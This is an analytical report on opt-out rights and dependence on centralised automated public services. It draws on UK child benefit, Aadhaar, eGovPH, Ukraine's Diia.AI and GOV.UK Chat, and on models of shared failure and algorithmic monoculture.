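# Opt-out rights, exit options and dependence on centralised automated public services

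## What a centralised automated service is and what leaving it can mean

A centralised automated public service is one that most people can reach only through a single shared system, in which software does much of the checking, deciding or delivering. Many governments now handle identity checks, benefits, permits or official mail this way. The attraction is speed and lower cost. In the United Kingdom, parents who claimed child benefit by post could wait 16 weeks for the first payment, while those who claim online can receive it in three days, according to *All grown up*, a press release from HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority that runs the benefit. The worry is that nearly everyone comes to depend on the same few components, so a mistake, an outage or a change of control in one of them affects most of the population.

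One proposed remedy is an opt-out right, a legal entitlement to decline an automated system and still receive the service. It is a form of exit, which means leaving a service or system, or credibly threatening to, instead of complaining from inside it. *Automation Anxiety* (Bhorat, 2023) argues for a general right to freedom from automated systems, which would give the people affected alternatives and leverage without dismantling the technology. It defines automation broadly, as tools that act by themselves to replace human work or add to it. Under that definition, a service counts as automated even if a clerk signs every decision, provided that software chose which files reached the clerk.

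### One claim, five layers

Child benefit is a weekly payment to people bringing up children. It goes to around 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024-25, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. A parent can claim from 48 hours after registering the birth. The government's web page *Make a claim* lists what they need: a birth certificate, bank details and, if they have one, a National Insurance number, which links a person to their tax and pension record. The claim also brings credits towards the state pension. Nobody is entitled to child benefit without claiming it, according to *CBTM02010*, a page of HMRC's staff manual. A parent who refuses all dealings with HMRC therefore gets no child benefit, so any useful form of exit must still involve some contact with HMRC.

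Her claim rests on five layers: an identity check, records, a decision rule, a contact channel and hosting.

Anyone who claims Child Benefit online first goes through an identity check. The *Claim Child Benefits beta assessment* (Central Digital & Data Office, 2023) reported that the login helped determine how parents could submit the new web form. Those who signed in through Government Gateway, the older government account, could often submit it digitally, while others had to print and post it. Since February 2026, new users have signed in through GOV.UK One Login instead. HMRC (2026) says that login covers over 200 services and expects it to become the single way into all government services online. Software matches the user to an HMRC record. The Digital Economy Act register's *Exchange of data between HMRC and GDS to support Identity Verification* describes a two-way link in which HMRC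 sends the Government Digital Service enough data for an identity check and receives enough back to make the match.

The records used to be held on Department for Work and Pensions systems. In February 2021 a new service went live on HMRC's own tax platforms, according to HMRC's *Impact assessment* (2021). HMRC also checks data on births, residency and immigration status before it pays a claim.

The decision rule broadly requires the claimant to be responsible for a child under 16, or for an older one still in approved education or training, and to live in the UK with a right to reside there. Software applies the rule on its own in simple cases. About 45% of digital claims are paid this way within three to five working days, and complex claims wait for a clerk, according to HMRC's *Child Services Consultation Group* (2026), the minutes of a meeting with charities and advice bodies.

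According to the same minutes, HMRC received 650,000 digital claims in 2025-26, or 88% of the total, which leaves roughly 90,000 by other routes. It keeps telephone and post open for people it regards as vulnerable or "digitally exempt". HMRC's *Child Benefit claim form CH2* (2023) is for people who cannot claim online, and the telephone is for those who can use neither the online service nor the form.

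Parents never see the hosting layer. The claim form runs on a platform that HMRC's digital services share, and that platform runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the American cloud company.

Software can take over any of these layers in whole or in part, but only some layers are shared between services. Child benefit has its own rule, while its login, hosting and much of its data also serve other services. A shared layer can become a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that depends on it. The AWS outage on 20 October 2025 affected public bodies that have very different rules and records but shared a host. They included the Home Office, the driver licensing agency, the Department for Work and Pensions and HMRC, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025).

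### Five things called opting out

People use "opting out" for at least five arrangements, and each reaches different layers.

| Kind of exit | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-digital channel | The contact channel, and usually the login | Records, decision rule, hosting |
| Human decision | Who applies the rule, or reviews the result | The data that person sees, and the other layers |
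| Withholding data | Part of the records | The rule, which may then go against the claimant |
| Fallback | Whichever layer has failed, for everyone, until it works again | The normal system once it returns |
| Supplier exit | Hosting, or another layer that a vendor runs | The rule, and usually the claimant's choices |

A non-digital channel is a counter, telephone line or postal route to the same service. It helps a parent who has no smartphone or cannot pass the login. It does much less for one who objects to the database. The new child benefit system of 2021 checked eligibility, verified most births automatically and moved 60% of claims to payment without a clerk. At that time parents still claimed on paper, since the online route did not yet exist. So whether a clerk typed in the form or a machine scanned it, its contents reached the same records and met the same rule as an online claim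 does today. (The 60% and the later 45% have different bases, so they do not show automation in retreat.)

Changing the channel does sometimes change how HMRC treats a claim. Military families stationed abroad found that the web form put them on the longer route for children born outside the UK, which requires more documents. HMRC now takes their claims by telephone and is testing a process that makes immediate awards in straightforward cases and accepts certified copies instead of originals. The treatment differs because HMRC attached a different procedure to the new channel, and a telephone line or paper form would not have that effect by itself.

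Withholding data, where possible, is a fuller way of opting out. A parent can claim Child Benefit without sending the birth certificate, but the claim takes longer, and she may have to start again if she doesn't send it when asked. However, much of the relevant data doesn't come from her. In a pilot in 2024, and on a larger scale from August 2025, HMRC gave the Home Office claimants' names, National Insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses. The Home Office compared these with passenger details that airlines must supply by law, and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. HMRC then suspended payments to 23,794 of them. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of these claims as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect.

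Some errors arose because people had cancelled a trip after the airline sent their details. Others arose because people had flown out and come back by ferry, or had flown from Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic over the land border, where no airline recorded them. Claiming on paper would presumably have given no protection, since the match used the claimant's record regardless of how the claim arrived.

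HMRC has a good reason not to let claimants keep their records out of the comparison, because the check exists to find people who move abroad without telling anyone, and they would have the strongest reason to opt out. HMRC put overpayments of child benefit from all causes at £270 million in 2024-25, and it estimates gross savings of £60 million from the 2025 enquiries. It also reasoned that targeted checks would burden families less than making every family reconfirm its eligibility periodically. These points support matching the data without an opt-out, but not the separate choice to stop payments before questioning claimants.

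Child benefit has an official opt-out, but it stops only the payments and leaves the record in place. Higher earners can use it to avoid a tax charge, and HMRC's *CH2 Notes* advise parents to claim even if they do not want the money. When HMRC restarted the travel checks in March 2026, it added a filter to remove people who had opted out of payments, which suggests that the matching could pick them up too.

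A human decision is one that a person makes, or reviews with the power to change it. In the travel-data case, HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility, and that staff took a manual step each time. If that account is right, a right to a human decision would have changed none of the 23,794 suspensions. The fault lay in the data and in a check that staff no longer made first. During the pilot, experienced officers had begun by looking in payroll records for signs of a continuing job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. For the larger exercise, HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. After bringing back a simpler version that autumn, HMRC automatically reinstated 5,327 payments.

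The 59% calls for some caution because HMRC had by then let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the auditors think probably lowered the standard of proof. Even so, the episode suggests that the quality of a human decision depends largely on the evidence, training and time the official has. The official's decision must also be entered in the automated system, or the old error can return with the next data match. In its non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the Biden White House asked agencies to enter a corrected decision throughout the system and to undo the consequences of the old one.

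A fallback is the arrangement that delivers a service to everyone when the main system fails. The paper form is not a fallback, because a postal route that handles some of 90,000 claims a year is not built to absorb another 650,000, and the clerks who open the envelopes cannot finish the work if the records are down. A fallback needs spare staff and some way of paying people without the failed layer. After the AWS outage, an MP asked what provision HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions had made for a major internet failure, and PublicTechnology reported assurances that the design of critical services should keep them running. Those assurances are about keeping the main system from failing and include little about what would happen if it did.

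Supplier exit is the government's own ability to leave a vendor or host without losing the service. HMRC has been trying for years to move out of data centres run by Fujitsu. PublicTechnology's *HMRC picks IBM for £11m project to exit Fujitsu datacentres* reported a deadline of June 2022, but in June 2025 HMRC awarded Fujitsu a £220.3 million bridging contract without competition. HMRC justified this in its notice *Data Centre Services & Project Services* (2025) by saying that no other contractor could take over applications on Fujitsu's infrastructure before HMRC had moved them. Economists call this lock-in, where switching costs keep a system in use even when a better one exists. The notice does not list the applications, so it is unclear whether child benefit is among them.

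HMRC now has until June 2028 to move from its existing data centres to a large public cloud, according to its *Procurement for the provision of Hyperscaler Services to enable Data Centre Exit* (2025). It published the award notice in March 2026, and Computer Weekly reported that AWS had been the only bidder. Since AWS already hosts the child benefit claim form, HMRC would leave one supplier by relying more heavily on another. Parents would notice no difference whether or not HMRC moved, and they could not bring about the move themselves.

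### Before the decision and after it

Opting out, fallback and appeal are better kept apart because they apply at different moments, although the White House blueprint put them under a single principle. A person opts out before the system has decided anything. A fallback starts when the system breaks, whether or not anyone asks for it. A person appeals after a decision, to get it reversed.

The travel checks show how people can lose money when neither an opt-out nor an appeal gives them much protection. In 2025 HMRC stopped the payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and sent a letter asking for proof of residence. Once HMRC had decided, the claimant could ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which HMRC looks at the case again, and could then appeal. Until then she could only answer the letter and wait. HMRC had finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November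 and 93% by the end of December, so some families who had done nothing wrong went without the money for two months or more. An appeal came too late to prevent this loss. An opt-out would hardly have helped either, because a parent who fills in a claim form for a newborn cannot foresee a data match years later, and HMRC may have no further contact with her until the child turns 16. HMRC closed the gap by changing its procedure, and since March 2026 claimants have had a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends payments.

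### Three questions and seven kinds of evidence

Dependence on child benefit's automated system varies by layer. About one claimant in eight avoids the website, and probably none avoids the records. Another question is whether exit helps to keep a system under oversight. In the autumn of 2025 the pressure on HMRC came from what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, which means trying to change a service from inside by complaint, vote, lawsuit, press or protest. Thousands of claimants rang, newspapers and the Treasury Committee took up the matter, and HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks. This did not require anyone to be able to leave, but one episode cannot settle whether voice works as well against an agency less willing to listen. A further question is what past failures and captures of public infrastructure show. Capture means that control of a system passes to someone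 who uses it for purposes its users or legislature did not authorise. That is worse than a badly run fraud check, and complaint may be useless against it.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and this report considers them one at a time because a sound finding of one kind can leave a related question open. Measures of use count the people who pass through a system but do not show whether they could have gone elsewhere. A formal model shows what follows if its assumptions hold. Political theory offers reasons why exit might discipline an institution or weaken it, but not how often either happens. Law determines what people may demand, which can be much more than they get in practice. Case reports trace a failure step by step, but they cannot supply a failure rate because investigators mostly write them after something has gone wrong. Experiments can isolate a cause, usually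 in a setting much smaller than a state. Opt-out statistics record the people who left but miss those who would have left if the route had been easier to find.

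## How much public life already runs through single systems

Official figures on automated public services mostly count users, downloads or transactions, which are not enough to measure dependence. Four measures cover most of what matters, and UK child benefit illustrates each.

| Measure | What to count | In UK child benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions | The part of all claims, checks or letters that passes through one system | 88% of claims come through the website, and probably all of them reach the same records |
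| Number of services sharing it | Services that stop or slow down if the component fails | Over 200 for the login, one for the decision rule |
| Availability of a substitute | Another route to the same result, and who may take it | Telephone and post, for people who cannot claim online |
| Time until harm | How long someone can go without the system before losing money, a right or a deadline | Until the next payment, for a family without savings |

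The four measures each apply to one layer at a time and do not combine into one number. If a system has a high share and a good substitute, people may simply like using it, but even a low share can be serious for the few who have no other route. Timing can matter more than everything else. If tax returns are due in January, a portal that handles nearly all of them can be down for a day in June and harm almost nobody.

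### Aadhaar and the missing denominator

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. To check someone's identity, an organisation sends the number and, for example, a fingerprint to a central system, which in the simplest case returns a yes or a no.

Aadhaar had nearly 1.34 billion live holders in March 2026 and had completed over 170 billion authentications, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament summarised in TelecomTalk's *Aadhaar World's Largest Biometric ID System With 134 Crore Live Holders* (2026). Neelkanth Mishra, chairman of the agency that runs Aadhaar, told a conference that it was handling around 100 million authentications a day by September. Panda's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026) reports that the agency is preparing for 250 to 300 million.

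At the current rate, there is an average of one check per Aadhaar holder about every 13 days. To work out the share of identity checks that go through Aadhaar, one would also need to know how often people used a voter card, a passport or a ration card instead, or were recognised by the clerk. The total counts authentications, not completed services, so somebody whose fingerprint fails twice before it works may be counted three times.

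Mishra said that more than 600 entities now use Aadhaar, for purposes that include identifying welfare beneficiaries, telecom enrolment and raising risk capital. The number of services is probably much higher, because one ministry can run many schemes through a single connection.

Aadhaar is legally compulsory only for some purposes. In 2018 India's Supreme Court let the government require it for welfare benefits paid from central funds and for income tax, but struck down the requirement for bank accounts and mobile connections. Mishra still lists telecom enrolment among its uses, so the daily total includes both compulsory checks and checks that were voluntary, at least in law.

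A person can authenticate by fingerprint, iris scan, face or one-time code, so a labourer whose fingertips have worn smooth can use another method. Having several methods doesn't help someone whose record contains the wrong details, and none of them works when the central system is down, because they all query it.

How soon a failed check causes harm depends on the service. A customer can usually wait a few days for a SIM card, but a household that fails the check at a ration shop may go short of food the same week. Agencies must keep authentication logs for two years, and holders can see them. These logs may help someone prove later that a check took place, but by then the household has already gone without the grain.

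### eGovPH and a surge of its own users

The Philippine government's eGovPH app centralises a different layer, the channel people use to contact government. It combines digital IDs, travel declarations, document signing and an AI helper, and connects to thousands of national and local government systems. Daily Tribune's *eGovPH app restored after user surge triggers outage* gives 40 million as both the number of users and the number of downloads. The two figures probably differ, because some people download the app again when they change phones and others may install it but never register. Even 40 million separate users would be only about a third of the population.

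In April 2026 the app failed for several hours over two days, and users could not log in, create accounts or complete transactions. David Almirol, the undersecretary in charge of e-government, said there had been no hack or data breach. He said a rush of simultaneous transactions had overwhelmed the servers, especially after the department launched new features. The department took the platform offline to add capacity. Users saw error messages with instructions to try again after several seconds, which would have added to the load on the servers.

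During the outage, a rush for a new feature also shut out people who had come for other services, because they all shared one platform. With separate systems, the rush would have slowed only the new feature. But the shared platform also let the department restore access to everything by adding servers in one place. Almirol told Sadongong, a reporter for the newspaper *Tempo*, that expanding the servers was all it would take to prevent a repeat. He also expected demand to grow as more services joined, so capacity will have to grow before each launch.

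How much harm the outage did is less clear. Neither newspaper gives the number of failed transactions or reports anyone missing a deadline. A few hours' delay hardly matters to most people signing a document, but it could matter a great deal to a traveller at an airport who still has to file a declaration. The failure was in the app, and the connected systems may well have kept working through their own websites and counters. The outage was therefore much milder than the September 2025 fire in a South Korean government data centre, which disabled the machines running hundreds of services.

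### Assistants that answer and agents that act

Ukraine has gone further than most countries in letting people use a language model to deal with the state. Diia, its government portal and app, has more than 24 million users and offers over 170 services, according to Biometric Update's *Ukraine expands Diia.AI with voice-based access to government services*. Diia.AI, an assistant that can also carry out tasks, opened on the portal in September 2025 and in the app in May 2026.

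A user of Ukraine's Diia.AI agent can ask in writing for a residency certificate, for herself or her child, and receive it in the app within minutes. The agent also notifies people of traffic fines and sends a payment link, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026). On the portal, it issues income certificates and gives advice about other services. The ministry describes all this as an open beta test.

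None of these tasks involves deciding what someone is entitled to. A certificate reproduces what a state register already holds. In harder cases, the agent helps the user apply and others make the decision. *Diia.AI* (2026), an entry that Ukraine's contact point submitted to the OECD's policy database, gives the example of a user who reports damage to her home. The agent suggests the compensation programme, explains how to upload photographs and guides her through an application, which then goes to a commission.

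However, the agent does choose which service to suggest. If it fails to mention a programme, the user may never apply. She will then have no refusal to appeal against and, unlike someone wrongly refused, no letter to alert her.

Diia's AI assistant runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model through Google's Vertex AI cloud platform, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025), which adds that AI tools on two education platforms, Mriia and Diia.Osvita, will also use Gemini. The ministry says that sensitive data stays inside Diia's own secure perimeter. That protects confidentiality, but it would not keep the assistant working if Google's service failed or Google withdrew it. Ukraine is developing an alternative, a national language model called Siaivo, with the telecoms company Kyivstar, according to EconoTimes'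 *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

The three million in that title is the ministry's own figure for the mobile agent, and equals about one in eight of Diia's users. Dependence on the agent still looks low, because people can find the same services in the app's menu or visit a staffed service centre. But the government has also authorised AI on the platform that the centres' staff use, to automate part of their work and help with training, according to Daily News' *ШІ допомагатиме адміністраторам ЦНАПів надавати послуги та підвищувати рівень знань* (2026). People who visit a centre to avoid AI may therefore still get answers it drafted.

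GOV.UK Chat, the British equivalent, does less. It answers questions inside a phone app, using some 80,000 pages of official guidance, and users have to opt in. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology states in its transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, that the tool makes no decisions and takes no actions for users. Hargrove (2026) reported for the Government Digital Service, in *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, that it handled more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people in the seven weeks between its quiet release and its official launch in May 2026. HMRC, the tax authority, alone takes about 100,000 calls a day, so Chat's seven-week total was roughly a seventh of HMRC's calls for one day.

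Chat has also already changed supplier, moving from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's Claude, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). The switch was easy compared with HMRC's years of trying to leave Fujitsu's data centres, presumably because Chat was still at the trial stage, keeps no claimants' records and works from public web pages. But it did not spread the risk at every layer, because the new version runs through Amazon's Bedrock platform (government blog post, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026) and Amazon also hosts the child benefit claim form.

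Anthropic is to help build a second government assistant, for job seekers. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that Anthropic's engineers are working with officials so that the government can eventually run the system alone, and that users can opt out at any time.

### One model in several layers

Older shared software usually does one job. A login service does not decide who qualifies for child benefit, and a fault in the child benefit rule does not affect driving licences. A language model can answer a parent's question, draft the official's decision and summarise the file for the person who reviews it, and it can do the same work for the tax, benefits and licensing agencies. The contact channel, the decision rule and the review could then all depend on one product from one company.

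Suppose the model gets a rule on residence wrong. The assistant tells a mother that she does not qualify. She applies anyway, and a drafting tool recommends refusal. She asks for a review, and the summary given to the reviewer leaves out the fact that would have helped her. To her, three parts of the state seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, but all three results come from the same mistake.

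Neither Diia.AI nor GOV.UK Chat works like this today. Agencies can also reduce the risk by giving the model different instructions and documents, using different models for decisions and reviews, and having staff read the original file. Sharing also means that one correction can fix an error in every service. But the second measure, the number of services that share a component, becomes harder to observe. A claimant cannot see which model drafted her refusal, whereas eGovPH is visible to the travellers who use it.

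Procurement data give only a rough idea of how much public life runs through single systems. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) cites more than 1,500 AI contracts in the British public sector, worth a reported £3.35 billion. He calls for changes to procurement to avoid vendor lock-in. These figures measure spending and don't show whether dozens of contractors are reselling the same model or using different ones.

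### When software sends the requests

The public has language models too. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) study what happens when AI makes it so easy to write to the government that services struggle to cope. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots, which can search the web, as agents.

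People tend to apply when the benefit they expect exceeds the trouble of applying, so more people apply when applying gets easier. Many agencies have relied on difficult forms, knowingly or not, to keep demand within what their staff could handle.

The researchers searched for cases across 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and freedom of information. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected by AI. Other model calls gathered evidence on each candidate and reviewed it sceptically for up to five rounds, and a human reviewer made the final choice. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to reduce the effort or expense of applying, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI.

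Only 84 cases in 11 countries passed. In 58 of them, government officials had attributed the surge to AI. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases, and in half of all cases they also became more numerous. In 87%, the surge came from text that had become easy to produce, which people mostly still submitted by hand. Some German social courts attributed much of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some letters in that case ran to more than 4,000 pages.

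The study does not establish how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. The search covered only positive cases, only 25 of the 84 have figures over time, and some of the rises began before the release of ChatGPT. The search may also have missed many surges, because officials can recognise AI prose in a long letter but not in a web form with short boxes. The strain so far seems moderate. Schmitz and his co-authors expect that governments can stop most floods, and are more worried about how governments will do it.

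The quickest methods make applying harder again. Governments can charge fees, limit the number of requests, close digital channels or require people to attend in person. They had added similar obstacles in 14 of the cases, including one in which Japanese authorities blocked submissions to a public consultation based on the sender's internet address. Such obstacles deter poor and vulnerable people most, including those who never used AI.

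Human channels could become scarcer even if no government sets out to close them. Suppose a postal team has 500 staff hours a week and spends half an hour on each of 1,000 letters. If some people start using software that writes longer letters, and the average time rises to 36 minutes, the team finishes only 833. Its backlog then grows by 167 a week, although nobody is writing more often. After six weeks about 1,000 letters are waiting, which is more than a week's work. People who write because they cannot use the website have to wait in the same queue.

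Requiring everyone to come in person could have a similar effect. It is a good defence against applications submitted by software, and it gives the government a reason to keep its counters open. But it also puts people who would happily have applied online in the same queue as those who need the counter.

Agencies can instead respond with their own software. Governments did this in 21 of the cases, introducing AI tools mostly for single steps such as detecting forged medical certificates. Such tools could also support human channels. DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions, which would free staff for complex cases. Whether callers benefit depends on whether the department keeps those staff on the telephones or cuts their numbers because queues are shorter.

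The paper also recommends adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services. An agency could then limit the number of requests per person and fill in much of the form itself, which would help honest applicants. The checks are a sensible defence against mass submissions, but they would make more services depend on the identity system. A government that adopts them therefore has more reason to provide another way for people who cannot pass.

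### Heavy use and missing alternatives

Usage figures would look the same in a country where 95% of people chose the website over a well-staffed office and in one where 95% used it because the office had closed. They can also rise without any change in dependence. Kanchwala (2026), in *Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents*, reports that Mishra expects people to delegate Aadhaar authentication to AI agents. If agents authenticate more often than their owners did, the daily total will rise even though nobody needs Aadhaar more than before.

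Low use of a service does not prove free choice either. Non-users include people who failed to log in and gave up, and people who never heard of the benefit.

To tell whether people use a system by choice or necessity, a government would need to record how many ask for another route, how many get one, how long they wait, and whether they receive the same result. Denmark at least counts the people exempt from Digital Post, its compulsory electronic mailbox. Agencies could also learn from outages by recording how many users reached a counter or telephone line instead and how many waited for the system to return.

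Figures for the older channels need the same caution. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that, besides HMRC's 100,000 daily calls, the British driver licensing agency processes around 45,000 letters a day and the environment department still runs more than 500 services on paper forms. Many people therefore still use a non-digital channel. Some prefer it, but others may be ringing because they have just tried the website without success, or writing because the service has never had one.

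## Models of shared failure, shared error and lock-in

What happens to people when a shared system fails depends on how often each part fails and whether the parts tend to fail together, which usage counts do not measure. Simple models can work out the consequences, but only from assumed figures, and those in the worked examples here are illustrative. The most important assumption is usually independence, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely.

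### Components in a chain

Suppose an online claim needs four components at once: the login, the records, the decision software and the host. Each works 99.9% of the time, so each is down for just under nine of the 8,760 hours in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that all four are working is 0.999⁴, or about 99.6%. The service is then down for about 35 hours a year, four times as long as any one component. Adding the website as a fifth component of the same quality raises the total to about 44 hours.

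Independent failures are close to the worst case here. If the four components always failed at the same time, the claimant would lose only nine hours. So putting the login and the records on one host does no harm to someone who needs all four components, provided that the host is as reliable as separate ones would be. A shared host does harm people who need several different services, because they can no longer use one while another is down.

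An annual total also does not show how long each outage lasts. Thirty-five hours a year could mean six minutes a day, which would hardly matter to anyone, or one two-week outage every ten years.

### Backups and common causes

With a backup, the service stops only when both copies are down. Suppose two data centres each work 99% of the time and either can carry the whole service. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 0.01%. That is 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for one site.

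The multiplication is wrong if something can disable both sites at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can defeat the purpose of a backup, and they trace the first guideline on modelling it to a 1975 American reactor safety study. Risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants still treat such failures as important contributors to risk, according to Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*.

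The simplest way to include them is to split each site's downtime into two parts. Let q be the share of time that one site is down, and β the fraction of that downtime with a cause that hits both sites. The service is then down for about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

of the time. With q at 1% and β at a tenth, the shared part is 0.1% and the independent part only 0.0081%. Together they come to about 9.5 hours a year, of which shared causes account for 8.8.

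| Arrangement, each site working 99% of the time | Hours down per year |
|---|---|
| One site | 88 |
| Two sites, no shared causes | 0.9 |
| Two sites, a tenth of downtime shared | 9.5 |
| Three sites, a tenth of downtime shared by all | 8.8 |
| Two sites, a twentieth of downtime shared | 5.2 |

A third site therefore saves about 40 minutes a year, while halving the shared causes saves more than four hours. Agencies can do this by giving the two sites different power supplies, maintenance crews and administrator accounts, or by installing software updates at one site a week before the other. But β is hard to measure. If a site has five outages a year and a tenth of them hit both sites, the agency sees one shared outage every two years. It would need a long record to tell whether the shared fraction is a tenth or a twentieth.

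### When two agencies make the same mistake

Decision errors can be modelled in a similar way. Suppose two agencies each wrongly reject 10% of eligible applicants. If their errors are independent, both reject the same person in 1% of cases. If they use one model that makes the same errors for both agencies, both reject the same 10%.

Two agencies make the same total number of wrongful rejections, 20 for every 100 people who apply to both, whether their errors are independent or they share a model. With independent errors, 19 people are wrongly rejected at least once, including one who is rejected twice. With a shared model, 10 people are rejected twice and the other 90 are unaffected. If builders need permits from both agencies before starting work, the shared model wrongly stops 10 of every 100, while separate models stop 19. But the shared model is worse when the second agency could have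 made up for the first one's mistake, for example by paying a different benefit to someone who would otherwise have no income, or when the second decision is a review of the first.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this concentration by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example, independent agencies score 1 and agencies that share a model score 10.

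They then tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. In one set of tests, they used American census records to train separate models to predict whether someone had a job, had health insurance, or fell below an income threshold. In one version they trained all the models on the same people's records, and in the other they trained each model on different people's records. Sharing the records generally raised the score, though not in every run. Accuracy was almost identical in both versions, so an agency that checked only its own error rate would not have noticed the difference. The effect was small for racial groups and larger for individuals, so a fairness audit by group could miss it.

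Sharing a large pre-trained model had less predictable results. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the shared model's much broader training kept the models built on it from picking up the quirks of one small dataset. With text, the results depended on how the developers adapted the model. These 2022 experiments used much weaker models than agencies can buy now.

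### A test on recent language models

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from ten companies, all released in 2025 or later. Each model chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. The applicants and vacancies were artificial but drew on real data about 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They ran every comparison 20 times, swapping the order of the applicants halfway through. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

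The raw models, trained only to predict text, excluded 5.6% of applicants in this way. After post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant, they excluded 17.3%. Ten independent coin tosses would have excluded about 1%.

Shared error probably does not explain most of the increase, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications, and models that judge those well should agree about weak applicants. It is more worrying that post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40, although the profiles were otherwise the same. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after post-training.

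The most useful finding for a government is that models from ten different companies agreed so much. An official who orders a second opinion from another supplier's model may get a less independent one than they would expect from the contract. It is uncertain how much less independent it would be in benefits decisions, because the study used short profiles instead of full applications, and models small enough to run on a single processor. The models also had to choose between two people, whereas a benefits agency can accept both.

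### When shared decisions are unfair or inaccurate

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that one arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody, but that an arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when many decision-makers share it. If one manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, a rejected applicant can apply to another employer. If every employer buys the same software and it has learned that accidental pattern, they all reject the applicant. They argue that exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They propose making decisions less uniform, partly through randomness, since several models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals.

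Creel and Hellman's argument applies differently to benefits than to jobs. They confine it to fields without fixed criteria and accept that other rights can make a single arbitrary decision wrong. Benefit law does set criteria, so an agency that refuses an eligible parent wrongs her even if no other agency repeats the mistake. The agency also cannot decide her entitlement by lottery, but it could vary which model selects claims for extra checks, so that the same unusual but honest family is not selected every year.

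A separate argument is that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average, even if that algorithm is better than each alternative. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and the later one takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the later firm hires the second candidate on the same list, so the list's errors can affect both hires. The later firm's own ranking would have added new information.

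Under certain conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each of two firms does better by using a shared algorithm, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it. The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, it is about 4% of the total value of the people hired, and in another with three firms, it is about 0.2%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own rankings, sharing it is better for everyone. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

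Later work also suggests that the danger is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a bound on the loss in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) offer one reason in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. A firm can profit by looking for good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks. That protection is weaker in government, because a department may have to use a central platform and earns nothing by finding eligible people whom the platform has missed.

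Hedden and Raghavan also reject the claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many algorithms the firms use. The same holds for social housing or school places. They agree that with a fixed pass mark, more people succeed somewhere when the algorithms differ, but they dismiss this point for hiring because it assumes that extra jobs appear. For an entitlement such as child benefit, the equivalent assumption is reasonable, because there is no fixed number of places and the government is supposed to pay every eligible claimant. Their defence therefore doesn't apply to entitlements.

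Their better argument is that one system can contain several judgments. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that pooled their separate estimates into one shared score chose slightly better people than firms that kept their estimates apart, and both did better than firms sharing a single estimate. A benefits agency could similarly use three models and follow the majority. If each model wrongly rejects 10% of eligible claims and their errors are independent, the agency wrongly rejects 2.8%. But the hiring test suggests that models with independent errors are hard to find.

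### A small fallback and a long outage

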